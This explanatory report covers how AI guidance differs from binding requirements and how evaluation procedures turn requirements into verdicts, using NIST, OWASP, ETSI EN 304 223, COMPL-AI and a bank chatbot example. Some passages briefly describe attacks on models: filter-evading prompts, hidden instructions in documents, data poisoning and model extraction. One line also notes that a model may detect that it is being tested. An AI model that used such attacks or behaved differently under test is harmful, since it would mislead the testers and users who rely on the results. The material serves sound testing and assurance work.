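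The OCC, a US bank regulator, stated in a 2021 rule that its examiners would not criticise a bank for "violating" supervisory guidance, although they could refer to guidance for examples of sound practice. An examiner who objects to a bank's AI controls must therefore base the criticism on a law, a regulation or an unsafe practice. The bank may notice little difference in practice, because the same examiner cites the examples and decides whether the bank's practices are safe.

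### How guidance gains force

A contract, a statute or a regulator can give guidance legal weight while its wording stays the same.

A contract can make guidance binding. If the tender for the bank's chatbot says, "The supplier shall achieve the outcome in Measure 2.5," the winning supplier owes the bank that outcome, and the bank may be able to withhold payment if the supplier neglects it. But the tester still has no acceptance criterion, so the two sides could argue for months over whether 92% is "valid and reliable". A more careful buyer would require correct answers to at least 95% of 1,000 questions drawn from last quarter's customer chats. The chatbot at 92% would then fail the contract's test, though it still wouldn't have failed the NIST framework.

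Following guidance can help protect a company from liability under a statute. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It protects a company that discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through an internal review if the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework. Following the profile doesn't protect a company that never finds its violation, so the provision is narrower than the safe harbour for following NIST that lawyers often describe.

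It is unclear what would count as substantial compliance with the profile. NIST didn't write the profile's 200 or so suggested actions as requirements, and it notes that not all of them apply to everyone. A court might count the actions a company took, or ask whether the company dealt with the risks that mattered for its product. Because the reference is to the most recent version, NIST can also change the conditions of the Texas defence by revising the profile, without a vote by the state's legislature.

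Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered similar credit. A company that discovered and cured a violation would have had a defence if it otherwise complied with a recognised risk management framework such as NIST's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that the state never implemented the act, and a narrower law, SB 26-189, replaces it from 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the legislature dropped the duties on risk management and impact assessment in favour of notices, explanations and human review for people affected by automated decisions. It describes a 60-day opportunity to cure violations but no credit for following a framework, so a Colorado company no longer has the legal defence as a reason to use NIST's.

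The new law has already produced a dispute over informal guidance. Businesses asked the state's Department of Law for more time to comply. In a cover letter to its draft rules, the department replied that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" in the meantime. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions or define the violations it mentions. The Chamber wants a later compliance date or, failing that, the enforcement policy in the rules themselves. Business groups often prefer guidance to rules, but here the guidance was supposed to protect them, and they wanted protection they could rely on in court.

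### The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems

Regulators also publish guidance on how they interpret the law. Under the EU's AI Act, many duties for providers apply only if a system is "high-risk", so a provider first has to find out whether its system falls in that class. The Act requires the European Commission to provide guidelines and practical examples to help. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May and took comments until 23 July.

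The draft settles several points that providers might dispute. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement in a decision does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and the Commission would assess linked AI agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A disclaimer would not always take a system out of that class either. For example, a vendor might sell a general document-ranking tool whose terms of service exclude hiring, while its sales page shows a recruiter ranking CVs. On the Commission's reading, the exclusion would not be enough, because the vendor's marketing promotes the high-risk use.

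The vendor makes this assessment itself, supervised by national market surveillance authorities. The vendor can use the examples to test its reasoning, but the Commission warns that they are not exhaustive and that including a system among them does not make its use lawful.

The European Commission also states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a national authority classified the ranking tool as high-risk, the vendor could challenge the decision in a national court. That court could refer the question to the Court of Justice, which might agree with the vendor. In *Expedia* (2012), a competition case, the Court held that a Commission notice did not bind national authorities or courts.

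Few vendors will want to depart from the Commission's guidelines. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that national authorities are expected to follow them, so a vendor that doesn't should expect to defend its decision. In practice, most companies will treat the Commission's interpretation as binding until a court rules otherwise.

Some of what the Commission publishes to help companies is mandatory. It is preparing a template for the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that those users will have to use the template once it is final. The draft comes with an explanatory notice, so companies will get the compulsory form and advice about it together.

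### Who chooses what gets measured

The case for guidance is strongest where nobody knows how to write a good requirement. NIST's framework lists the lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness as a problem. A legislature that demanded a 1% limit on invented answers would also have to specify the test questions, and developers would then tune their models to those questions. Guidance is also quicker to produce. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk AI and had published only one standard by October 2026. Developers building systems in the meantime needed something to work from.

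Critics reply that guidance lets developers choose what others will judge them on. The NIST framework gives them a lot of freedom to do so. Measure 1.1 describes an organisation that starts with its most significant risks and documents those it will not or cannot measure, but the organisation decides which risks are significant. The vendor of the "culture fit" tool from New York's worked example could measure how often the tool is available and how well its scores predict managers' ratings, then record that it did not measure fairness because some groups of applicants were too small. A tester could object that there were more than enough men and women for a comparison, but the vendor would not have to answer or publish the record.

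The scientific argument does not justify all the freedom developers get. Because experts disagree about methods and thresholds, it supports leaving those open, but it gives much weaker support for leaving open what developers must test. There is no agreed limit on how often a bank's chatbot may invent an answer, but there is little doubt that the bank should measure how often it does. A law or contract could require the bank to measure and publish the rate, and leave the choice of method to guidance.

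New York's law on hiring tools works roughly like this, although the city also prescribes the calculation. The vendor of the "culture fit" tool can't leave sex and race out of the audit to avoid results that might look bad.

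## How an evaluation procedure turns a requirement into a test result

Suppose the contract for the bank's chatbot includes the sentence, "The chatbot shall give a harmful response to fewer than 1% of customer messages." This requirement includes a number, unlike the AISVS requirement on prompt injection, but a tester still can't start work because it doesn't specify which messages to send, how many to send, or who decides whether a response is harmful. An evaluation procedure specifies these details. The same chatbot can pass under one reasonable procedure and fail under another that specifies them differently.

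### The steps of a procedure

1. Choose the object. The tester could examine the language model alone, the whole application with its filters and connected tools, or the organisation that runs it. The contract is about the chatbot, so the object here is the application in the version that customers use.
2. Choose the method. The tester could send messages to the chatbot, read logs of past conversations, or interview the staff who handle complaints. Interviews may reveal problems, but they can't produce a rate.
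3. Draw the sample. A random selection of last quarter's customer messages represents ordinary use. A set of messages from professional attackers doesn't.
4. Define the metric and choose an evaluator. The metric is the number of harmful responses divided by the number of messages. The evaluator is the person or program that labels each response as harmful or harmless.
5. Set the acceptance criterion. The contract gives 1%, but the tester has to decide whether the measured rate must be below 1% or whether the results must show that the chatbot's true rate is.
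6. Run the test and record the evidence, including the chatbot's version and settings, the messages, the responses, the labels and the date.
7. Compare the result with the criterion and return a verdict.

The tester should settle everything up to and including the acceptance criterion before sending any messages. Otherwise, a tester who sees a result of 0.8% can choose whichever rule passes the chatbot, and one who sees 1.2% can drop some of the messages as unrealistic. The tester should also record the version, because the provider may update the model a week later, and the verdict would then apply to a chatbot that customers no longer use.

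Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, makes some of the same distinctions in its starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit separates tests of an application's output from tests of its components, and has different headings for what makes a good dataset, a good metric and a good evaluator.

### NIST SP 800-53A

Computer security provides the clearest older example. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogues security and privacy controls, and its companion, SP 800-53A, gives procedures for assessing them. NIST (2022) issued the current revision of SP 800-53A in January 2022 and a patch in November 2023.

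Each procedure has an objective, which is a set of statements that the assessor must determine to be true or not. It then lists possible objects of assessment for each of three methods. Examining means studying things such as policies, records and settings. Interviewing means talking to the people involved. Testing means operating a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with what was expected.

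Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, derived a set of procedures from SP 800-53A for organisations outside the US government that hold sensitive government information. One of these procedures covers privileged accounts, which give their users administrator powers. The assessor must determine three things:

- The organisation has defined which people or roles may have privileged accounts.
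- Only those people or roles have them.
- Users with privileged accounts have to use ordinary accounts for work that doesn't involve security.

Suppose a company's policy allows privileged accounts only for its six system administrators. The assessor examines the account list and finds nine privileged accounts. In an interview, an administrator explains that three belong to people who have left. The assessor then logs in with an ordinary account and tries to change a security setting, but the system blocks the change. The company has satisfied the statement about defining who may have a privileged account, but not the statement about restricting accounts to those people. The assessor records a separate finding for each statement, so the company can see what it needs to fix.

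The same pattern would suit v1.0-C9.4.3, the AISVS requirement on credential rotation, with separate findings for the schedule and for the rotation itself.

NIST allows only two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". An assessor who couldn't get enough information also has to return "other than satisfied", so that finding can mean either a failure or an inconclusive result. A buyer has to read the assessor's explanation to find out which.

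The procedures also leave many choices to the assessor. The list of objects under each method begins with "SELECT FROM", and Ross and Pillitteri say they expect no particular number of methods or objects. In NIST's abstract of SP 800-53A, Pillitteri describes the procedures as customisable and aligned with the organisation's risk tolerance. Assessors also choose a depth and a coverage for each method, and *800-53a*, a set of online notes on the document, lists the levels as basic, focused and comprehensive. According to the notes, the quality of the results depends on the assessor's reasons for choosing the methods and objects. Assessments under SP 800-53A could therefore differ widely in effort, from an afternoon reading policy documents to a month of testing.

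An assessor can often test an access control with a few attempts because ordinary software refuses the same forbidden action every time. A chatbot may answer the same message safely once and harmfully the next time, so the size and choice of the test sample matter much more.

### One test from the OWASP AI Testing Guide

The OWASP AI Testing Guide, first released in November 2025, describes how to test AI systems, whereas the AISVS lists what to verify. OWASP's repository contains 32 tests, of which 14 cover the application, 7 the model, 6 the infrastructure and 5 the data. The test closest to the bank's contract is AITG-APP-12, *Testing for Toxic Output*.

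In *owasp-ai-testing*, the developer mastepanoski turned the guide into instructions for AI agents and summarised each test. The summary gives the total number of tests as 44, so a tester should check it against OWASP's own files. AITG-APP-12 tests whether someone can induce the system to produce harmful, offensive, violent or sexual content. The tester tries role-playing scenarios, social engineering, borderline cases, several languages, and prompts designed to get past content filters. Signs of a problem include harmful output, a filter that creative wording can defeat, and moderation that differs between languages.

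This specifies the property, the method and the kinds of attack. In mastepanoski's version, the tester still has to choose the number of prompts, the languages, the evaluator and the acceptance criterion. Two testers could therefore both carry out AITG-APP-12 and get different results. One might send 20 role-playing prompts in English and find nothing, while the other might send 2,000 prompts in twelve languages and find nine harmful responses.

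Even with those gaps filled, the test wouldn't show whether the bank's chatbot meets its contract. A single harmful response in the test shows that an attacker can induce one, but the contract limits how often customers receive them. A chatbot could fail on 5% of attack prompts and still give harmful responses to only one customer message in 10,000. The notes on SP 800-53A similarly describe penetration testing as a way to find weaknesses and estimate the effort an attacker needs, not to verify a system's security features. The bank probably needs to test with both attack prompts and ordinary customer messages, but it should report the results separately.

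### Test types and metrics in ETSI TR 103 910

*Methods for Testing and Specification (MTS); AI Testing* (2025), or TR 103 910, from the European standards body ETSI, covers systems built with machine learning more generally. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, the German research institute developed the 90-page report with the University of Göttingen and Germany's Federal Network Agency, and the report provides metrics for correctness, robustness, freedom from bias and security.

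For each quality, ETSI separates the criteria from how to assess them. ETSI also covers how well a model suits its task, safeguards against exploitation, and explainability. The metrics in this table are examples for the bank's chatbot.

| Quality | What the tester could do | Possible metric |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Ask questions with known answers | Share of correct answers |
| Robustness | Repeat the questions with spelling mistakes | Drop in the share of correct answers |
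| Freedom from unwanted bias | Change only the customer's name or sex | Difference in outcomes between groups |
| Security | Hide instructions in a document that the chatbot reads | Share of attacks that succeed |

Fraunhofer FOKUS also highlights risk-based testing, which focuses testing where a failure would do the most harm. For the bank, that means more test messages about payments than about opening hours. This helps find dangerous faults but makes an overall rate harder to calculate. If payments make up half of the test messages but a tenth of real ones, the tester has to reweight the results before comparing them with the contract's 1%.

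TR 103 910 is a Technical Report, so it explains methods and sets no requirements. ETSI's TS 104 216 and TS 104 008 also concern assessment, but they are Technical Specifications.

### Four harmful responses in 500

The bank's tester draws 500 customer messages at random, sends each to the chatbot, and finds four harmful responses, a measured rate of 0.8%. If the procedure only requires the measured rate to be below 1%, the chatbot passes.

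A different sample of 500 messages might have produced two failures or seven. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the tester would see four or fewer failures about 44% of the time, so four failures are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

A stricter procedure uses an upper confidence bound. The tester finds the true failure rate at which 500 trials would have only a 5% chance of producing four or fewer failures. That rate, about 1.8%, is the one-sided 95% upper bound. If the procedure requires the bound to be below 1%, the chatbot does not pass, because the data do not rule out a true rate of 1.5%.

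The best verdict under the stricter procedure is inconclusive. The corresponding lower bound is about 0.3%, so the test hasn't shown that the chatbot breaks the limit either. A contract could treat any result other than a pass as a failure, and the two sides should agree on whether it does before the test.

With no failures, the calculation is simple. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of *n* harmless responses in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A tester who sees no failures therefore needs 299 trials to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Each failure raises the number:

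| Harmful responses found | Trials needed for a 95% upper bound below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 4 | 913 |

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. Someone who keeps adding trials until the bound drops below 1% has more than a 5% chance of passing a chatbot that doesn't meet the limit.

Both procedures can give the wrong result. A chatbot with a true rate of 1.5% would pass the simple rule, with four or fewer failures in 500, about 13% of the time. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.8% meets the contract but would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 9% of the time. Larger samples reduce both problems but cost more. For harmful responses, the upper bound seems the better choice because the supplier is the one claiming that the rate is below 1% and can pay for more trials if the evidence is insufficient.

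A low failure rate per message can also produce a high failure rate per user. If each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of producing a harmful response, ten attempts give a 7.7% chance of at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰), and a hundred give about 55%. The contract limits only the rate per message, so it doesn't protect the bank against a persistent attacker, who can easily make a hundred attempts.

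All these figures assume the trials are independent. If the tester had instead sent 50 messages ten times each, and the chatbot always treated a given message the same way, the 500 trials would contain only as much information as 50 trials. Even with no failures, the upper bound would then be about 5.8%.

The evaluator can also be wrong. If a program labels the responses and misses a quarter of the harmful ones, four detected failures suggest about 5.3 actual failures. The estimated failure rate is then nearly 1.1%, so the chatbot no longer passes even the simple rule.

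### Whether the test measures the property it names

Running more trials makes a result more precise, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If an evaluator meant to detect harm looks only for insults and threats, it will label a polite reply harmless even if the reply tells a customer to share a PIN with a stranger.

A test like this lacks construct validity, one of the three forms of validity in the NIST Playbook. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. A benchmark combines a task with a metric, and researchers use it to compare models. In GSM8K, for example, the property being tested is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

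The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 experts decided which papers to include and answered a fixed set of questions about the property, task, metric and claims in each one.

The reviewers found weaknesses in almost every paper. Although 78% defined the property they measured, nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one of the reviewers' examples, which is a problem for the bank's contract. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other papers have to work out for themselves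 whether a gap between two models could be due to chance.

Sampling was another weak point. In 27% of the benchmarks, researchers relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

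The review relied on experts' judgement, and when two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, 16% is low enough that somewhat different judgements wouldn't change the conclusion much. The review also covers only published research benchmarks, so it doesn't assess the private tests of developers and laboratories, though those tests often reuse public benchmarks.

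Bean and colleagues recommend defining the property precisely, controlling for other abilities that affect the score, and drawing a representative sample. If the bank's test requires answers in a strict format, the chatbot may score low only because it struggles with the format. The tester can check this by testing separately whether the chatbot can follow the format.

Scores should also correlate with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and not with measures of different properties (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a 2026 paper, applies these two ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. The bank could check whether versions of the chatbot that score badly also receive more complaints about harmful advice. If the scores instead follow the length of the answers, the test is flawed. Even a well-designed test can give misleading results if the model detects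 that it is being tested.

### COMPL-AI: from legal principles to benchmarks

The bank's contract specifies a rate, but the EU's AI Act is much broader. For example, it requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, tried to turn the whole Act into tests for language models. They took six ethical principles from the Act, derived technical requirements from each principle and the related articles, and matched those requirements with existing benchmarks or new tests where they could.

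| Principle | What they chose to measure | What the translation left out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Nothing | The whole principle |
| Technical robustness and safety | Consistency, effects of misspellings and paraphrases, resistance to attack prompts | How easily people can correct or reverse outcomes |
| Privacy and data governance | Bias and toxicity in training data, memorised books and personal data | Copyrighted material other than the selected books |
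| Transparency | Capabilities, calibration, watermarks, whether the model denies being human | Explanations of the model's outputs |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Biased answers, different treatment of different groups | Inclusion of diverse people in development |
| Social and environmental well-being | Toxic output, energy used in training | Long-term effects on society and democracy |

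Some of these gaps arise because Guldimann and colleagues tested models in isolation, while human oversight depends on the staff, interface and procedures around the model. They found no adequate tool for measuring explainability. For interpretability, they measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but a well-calibrated model can still fail to give a bank customer an understandable reason for its answer.

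They ran the suite on 12 models, nine open and three closed, and converted every result to a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B tied for the lowest, 0.72. Smaller models did badly on robustness, while all 12 avoided toxic output well. Fairness scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.63. All the models date from mid-2024 or earlier, so these results are out of date.

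Every model scored a perfect 1 for protecting personal data because the benchmark couldn't detect memorisation in any of them. Without access to the training data, the testers had to guess whose details a model might have memorised. Guldimann and colleagues call their own privacy and copyright benchmarks largely ineffective. Every model also scored 0 for traceability because none had a built-in watermark, which alone lowered GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score from about 0.95 to 0.71.

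The overall score is a simple average of the scores for five principles, so a strong result on one can hide a weak result on another. Mistral-7B scored 0.40 for robustness and safety but 0.99 for privacy and data governance. Without the privacy score, its average falls from 0.72 to 0.66. Guldimann and colleagues weighted everything equally because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But a provider can't make up for breaking one legal requirement by doing especially well on another.

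They also warn that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force. Even so, *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), a later summary, reports right after describing the benchmarks that none of the models fully complied with the Act. Guldimann and colleagues reached that conclusion mainly because developers had published too little about their training process and data, which someone could have found by reading the documentation without running any benchmarks.

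They hoped the work would contribute to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and called for clear standards on how to run such tests and interpret the results. The code now exists, but most of the standards for high-risk systems are still missing, so providers have little official help in deciding what level of robustness is "appropriate".

### Why a score alone is not a verdict

GPT-4 Turbo's 0.84 is neither a pass nor a fail, because neither the AI Act nor Guldimann and colleagues set a minimum score on COMPL-AI. Without the contract, the bank's 0.8% would not be a pass or a fail either. When there is no requirement to check against, the procedure produces only a measurement, like the 0.33 in New York's bias audit. That measurement could still be useful for comparing two chatbots or checking whether an update made one worse.

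Choosing a threshold after seeing the score doesn't fix this, because a developer with a result of 1.8% can announce a limit of 2%. It is more honest to publish the rate with its upper bound and not say that the system passed. A company that wants a chatbot for children may need a rate below 0.1%, and it can use the same 500 trials to reject the bank's chatbot.

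## One security standard followed from requirement to assessment

ETSI divides the requirements, guidance and evaluation procedure for AI security into separate documents. The requirements are in EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and the guidance is in TR 104 128, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The evaluation procedure is planned for TS 104 216, which the UK public-sector news service Wired-Gov reported was still in development in January 2026. Without it, testers have to work out how to assess a system from the wording of the requirements.

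EN 304 223 covers AI models and systems that organisations intend to deploy, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. Most of its provisions apply to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and to system operators, who deploy and maintain it. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model and runs it for its customers is both a developer and a system operator.

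### From voluntary code to European Standard

The text began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025 after a consultation in which 80% of respondents supported the government's plan. In the code, "shall" marks "a requirement for the voluntary Code". As in an ISO standard, the requirement binds only those who claim to conform.

Respondents also wanted to know how to put the code into practice. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* page, the government commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language model applications. It planned to submit both documents to ETSI. ETSI (2025) published the requirements as Technical Specification TS 104 223 in April 2025 and the guide in May. It adopted the requirements as a European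 Standard after an approval procedure that ran from September to December.

National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 as a national standard and to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Estonia's was quick. The catalogue entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) shows the standard as valid from 31 December 2025 and gives "None" under directives or regulations. So the text gained standing among standards bodies, but a developer in Tallinn can still ignore it unless a law or contract makes it binding. (A harmonised standard, which supports a particular EU law, has a different legal role.)

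The wording hardly changed between the UK code and the European Standard that grew out of it. The three provisions traced below are the same in both, and the standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". The trade body techUK reports in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the government will now update its code to match the standard.

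The biggest change was in the references. In the April specification, ETSI listed 21 outside documents as normative references, "necessary for the application" of the text. They included a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software, and both a NIST draft and the final version that replaced it. It seems unlikely that anyone expected a developer to conform to all of these. In the European Standard, ETSI moved all 21 to the informative references and left the normative list empty. This makes conformity easier to define, because every requirement is in the standard itself. But the 21 documents also included catalogues of attacks on AI systems, and the standard has no catalogue of its own.

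### Seventy-two provisions

Clause 5 of EN 304 223 contains 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles. Of these, 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should" and four use both.

| Phase | "Shall" only | "Should" only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 15 | 8 | 3 | 26 |
| Secure development | 21 | 9 | 1 | 31 |
| Secure deployment | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
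| Secure end of life | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 45 | 23 | 4 | 72 |

The count treats each numbered item, including sub-items such as 5.1.1-1.1, as one provision. Provision 5.2.2-3, on separate environments for development, therefore counts once even though it contains three "shall" statements. An assessor who counted each duty separately would get a higher total.

The standard recommends, but does not require, much of what a security tester would most like to see. Operators "shall" log what the system and its users do, but they "should" analyse the logs, so an operator can conform without analysing them. Developers "shall" test a system before releasing it, but the use of independent security testers is only recommended. Of the 23 provisions that use only "should", 11 come under three principles: human responsibility, testing and monitoring.

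The four mixed provisions need a separate finding for each part. Under 5.1.3-1, developers and operators must analyse threats to their systems, but ETSI only recommends that they cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (planting malicious examples in training data). Under 5.1.2-7, a company that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence, but only "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard. The bank can therefore conform even if its model supplier doesn't.

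ETSI writes in the guide that companies follow the recommendations "unless they are not appropriate". A tester could reasonably ask a company why it skipped one. But the guide is a Technical Report, which can't impose requirements, so a company doesn't fail for lacking a good answer.

### How the guide works

The guide was written for the April specification, but its provision numbers match those in the European Standard. For each provision, ETSI describes the threat, suggests controls and applies them to four scenarios:

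- an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's model
- a software company that trains an open-access model further to detect fraud
- a provider of a large model that handles text, audio and images
- a small organisation that develops an open-access language model for a specific use, such as legal work.

The fraud-detection company is the most useful example for following the three provisions because it starts from someone else's model and supplies its own to clients. Suppose those clients are banks that use its model to flag suspicious payments.

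ETSI notes that other solutions can meet the provisions. It says the guide can help with writing a test plan but does not cover methods for verifying conformity. A tester can therefore learn from the guide what a good control looks like, but still has to decide what evidence is enough.

### Provision 5.2.4-1.2: publish hashes

ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they supply to others, "to allow them to verify the authenticity of the components". A hash is a short string calculated from the contents of a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different hash. Recipients can calculate a component's hash and compare it with the one the developer published.

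The guide's advice varies by scenario. The fraud-detection company should give clients hashes for the models it shares with them. The developer of the open-access model should publish a hash for each version on model hubs, on its website and in its code repository. Using several places helps because an intruder who replaces the model and its hash on a hub would still have to change the hash on the website. For the chatbot, ETSI marks the provision "Not applicable", presumably because an organisation that uses a model over the internet has no model files to hand out.

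The tester first needs a list of the files the company supplies to clients. The tester downloads them as a client would, calculates their hashes and compares them with the published ones. If all the hashes match, the verdict is pass. If any file has no published hash, or its published hash belongs to an older version, the verdict is fail. If the company won't say which files it supplies, the tester can't know whether all of them were checked, and the verdict is inconclusive.

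The provision doesn't name a hash function. The guide suggests SHA-256, but a company could use MD5, an old function for which attackers can construct two different files with the same hash. A strict tester could argue that MD5 no longer lets clients verify authenticity. It would be simpler for ETSI to exclude weak functions in the next edition.

After passing the assessment, the company can say, "We published SHA-256 hashes for all four files of version 3.2, and a tester confirmed that they match." The pass doesn't show that the model is safe to use, because the hashes would also match if someone had poisoned the training data.

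### Provision 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations

A developer or system operator "shall re-run evaluations" on a model that someone else has released before using it. This is a sensible precaution, since the original developer may have tested the model under favourable conditions or for a different purpose. The fraud-detection company must therefore re-evaluate the open-access model it builds on.

The provision doesn't specify which evaluations to re-run. "Re-run" suggests repeating existing tests, but the original developer may have kept its tests private. The company could also read the provision as an instruction to run its own tests on each model it adopts, and the guide supports that reading. ETSI advises companies to build reusable test suites for performance, accuracy, security and drift (a gradual change in how well the model works). In its fraud example, a change in money laundering law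 makes some previously normal payments suspicious, including smaller ones. The company uses its test suite to check whether the model still works under the new definition.

For the chatbot, however, the guide suggests that the organisation "consult external evaluations" or conduct its own tests. A bank that only consulted external evaluations would be following the guide, but a tester could still fail it on the requirement, because reading another company's results is not re-running an evaluation. Only the standard's wording counts for conformity, so the bank could reasonably complain about the guide but not about the verdict.

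The evidence is a test record that identifies the model version, the tests run, the date and the results. The tester compares the date with the day the company started using the model. The verdict is a fail if no tests were run, and probably inconclusive if the record is undated. The provision doesn't apply to a company that uses only models it trained from scratch.

The company can pass even if the model performs poorly. Suppose it tests the open-access model on 1,000 known frauds, finds that the model misses 400, and adopts it anyway. The company still passes this provision because it re-ran the evaluation. Other provisions require it to manage security risks, but none sets a maximum for missed frauds.

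The company can therefore claim that it re-ran a named set of tests on a named version of the base model before using it. It would be false to say that the model "passed its evaluations under EN 304 223", because the standard contains no evaluation that a model could pass. A client should ask for the test results, which the company must have anyway.

### Provision 5.1.2-2: withstand attacks

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to design and implement AI systems that can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Of the three provisions, it is the closest to what clients care about and by far the hardest to assess.

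ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. For the fraud-detection model, this includes a thief who splits a stolen €9,000 into thirty payments of €300 so that they look like ordinary shopping. The standard doesn't list the attacks that a system has to withstand, and it doesn't define "withstand". There are at least three ways to read it:

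- No attack succeeds. Hardly any AI system could meet this, since a persistent attacker can keep trying. ETSI itself accepts in 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls.
- Some attacks succeed, but the system limits the damage and recovers. If thirty small payments get past the model, for example, a daily limit on transfers could still stop most of the money.
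- The designers considered attacks and built in defences, whether or not the defences work well. ETSI's exact wording, "designed and implemented to withstand", gives this reading some support, but it would let a company pass on its paperwork.

ETSI's guide advises organisations to plan how to limit the damage from breaches, since they don't always prevent them. They should model the threats, choose standard controls and link each control to test cases that check whether it works. The design should also cover monitoring, incident response and recovery. For fraud detection, the threats ETSI names are poisoning, evasion (as with the split payments) and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries. For chatbots, it recommends checking inputs to prevent prompt injection.

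A tester could collect several kinds of evidence:

- the threat model, and whether it covers the attacks that the guide names
- the list of controls, with their test cases and results
- the results of new attacks that the tester devises
- the system's response to malformed data, such as a payment with a negative amount or no date
- what happens to payments when the tester switches the model off.

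If the company never considered attacks, the verdict is fail under any reading of the requirement. It should also be fail if the system approves every payment when the model crashes. The tester has no criterion for results between a clear failure and a perfect defence, which no test can prove. If six of 300 attacks get through and the transfer limit stops further losses, one tester might call the result a pass and another a fail. The more accurate verdict is inconclusive, unless the company and its client agreed beforehand on the attacks and the tolerable losses.

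The company can truthfully say, at most, something like, "In March, testers tried these 300 attacks on version 3.2. Six succeeded, and the transfer limit contained the losses." The test does not support the much broader claim that "our system withstands adversarial attacks," even though that claim sounds like the standard.

### Controls that depend on the operator's risk tolerance

A company might try to use another provision, 5.1.3-1.3, to settle what "withstand" means. It requires operators to apply controls to the risks they find, based on considerations "including the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Organisations also set their own risk tolerance under the NIST framework, but that framework is voluntary guidance, whereas 5.1.3-1.3 is a mandatory "shall" provision.

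In the guide, ETSI suggests scoring each risk by its likelihood and impact, so the same weakness can get different scores in different uses. For example, the risk from hidden instructions in documents is rated high for a chatbot that helps with recruitment but low for one that summarises internal documents. This is sensible because the same controls would be too weak for the first or too expensive for the second.

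It also means two banks with the same fraud-detection system and the same risks can apply different controls and both pass. If a cautious bank has a person review every payment above €1,000 and a less cautious one reviews none, a tester can only check each bank against its own risk tolerance. The provision doesn't require the bank to write that tolerance down. If the bank hasn't, the tester can't tell whether the controls match its tolerance, and the bank could later choose a tolerance that fits its existing controls.

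However, 5.1.2-2 contains no exception for risk tolerance. A bank that decides to accept the risk of a certain attack may satisfy 5.1.3-1.3 and still have a system that doesn't withstand the attack. The tester should assess the two provisions separately and report the risk tolerance next to the verdict on 5.1.3-1.3.

### Why two assessors can use different tests

ETSI lists both the guide and TS 104 216 as informative references, which "are not required for conformance". EN 304 223 therefore won't require anyone to use the assessment specification, even once it is available. One assessor could follow TS 104 216 while another uses their own method, and both could report on conformity to the same standard.

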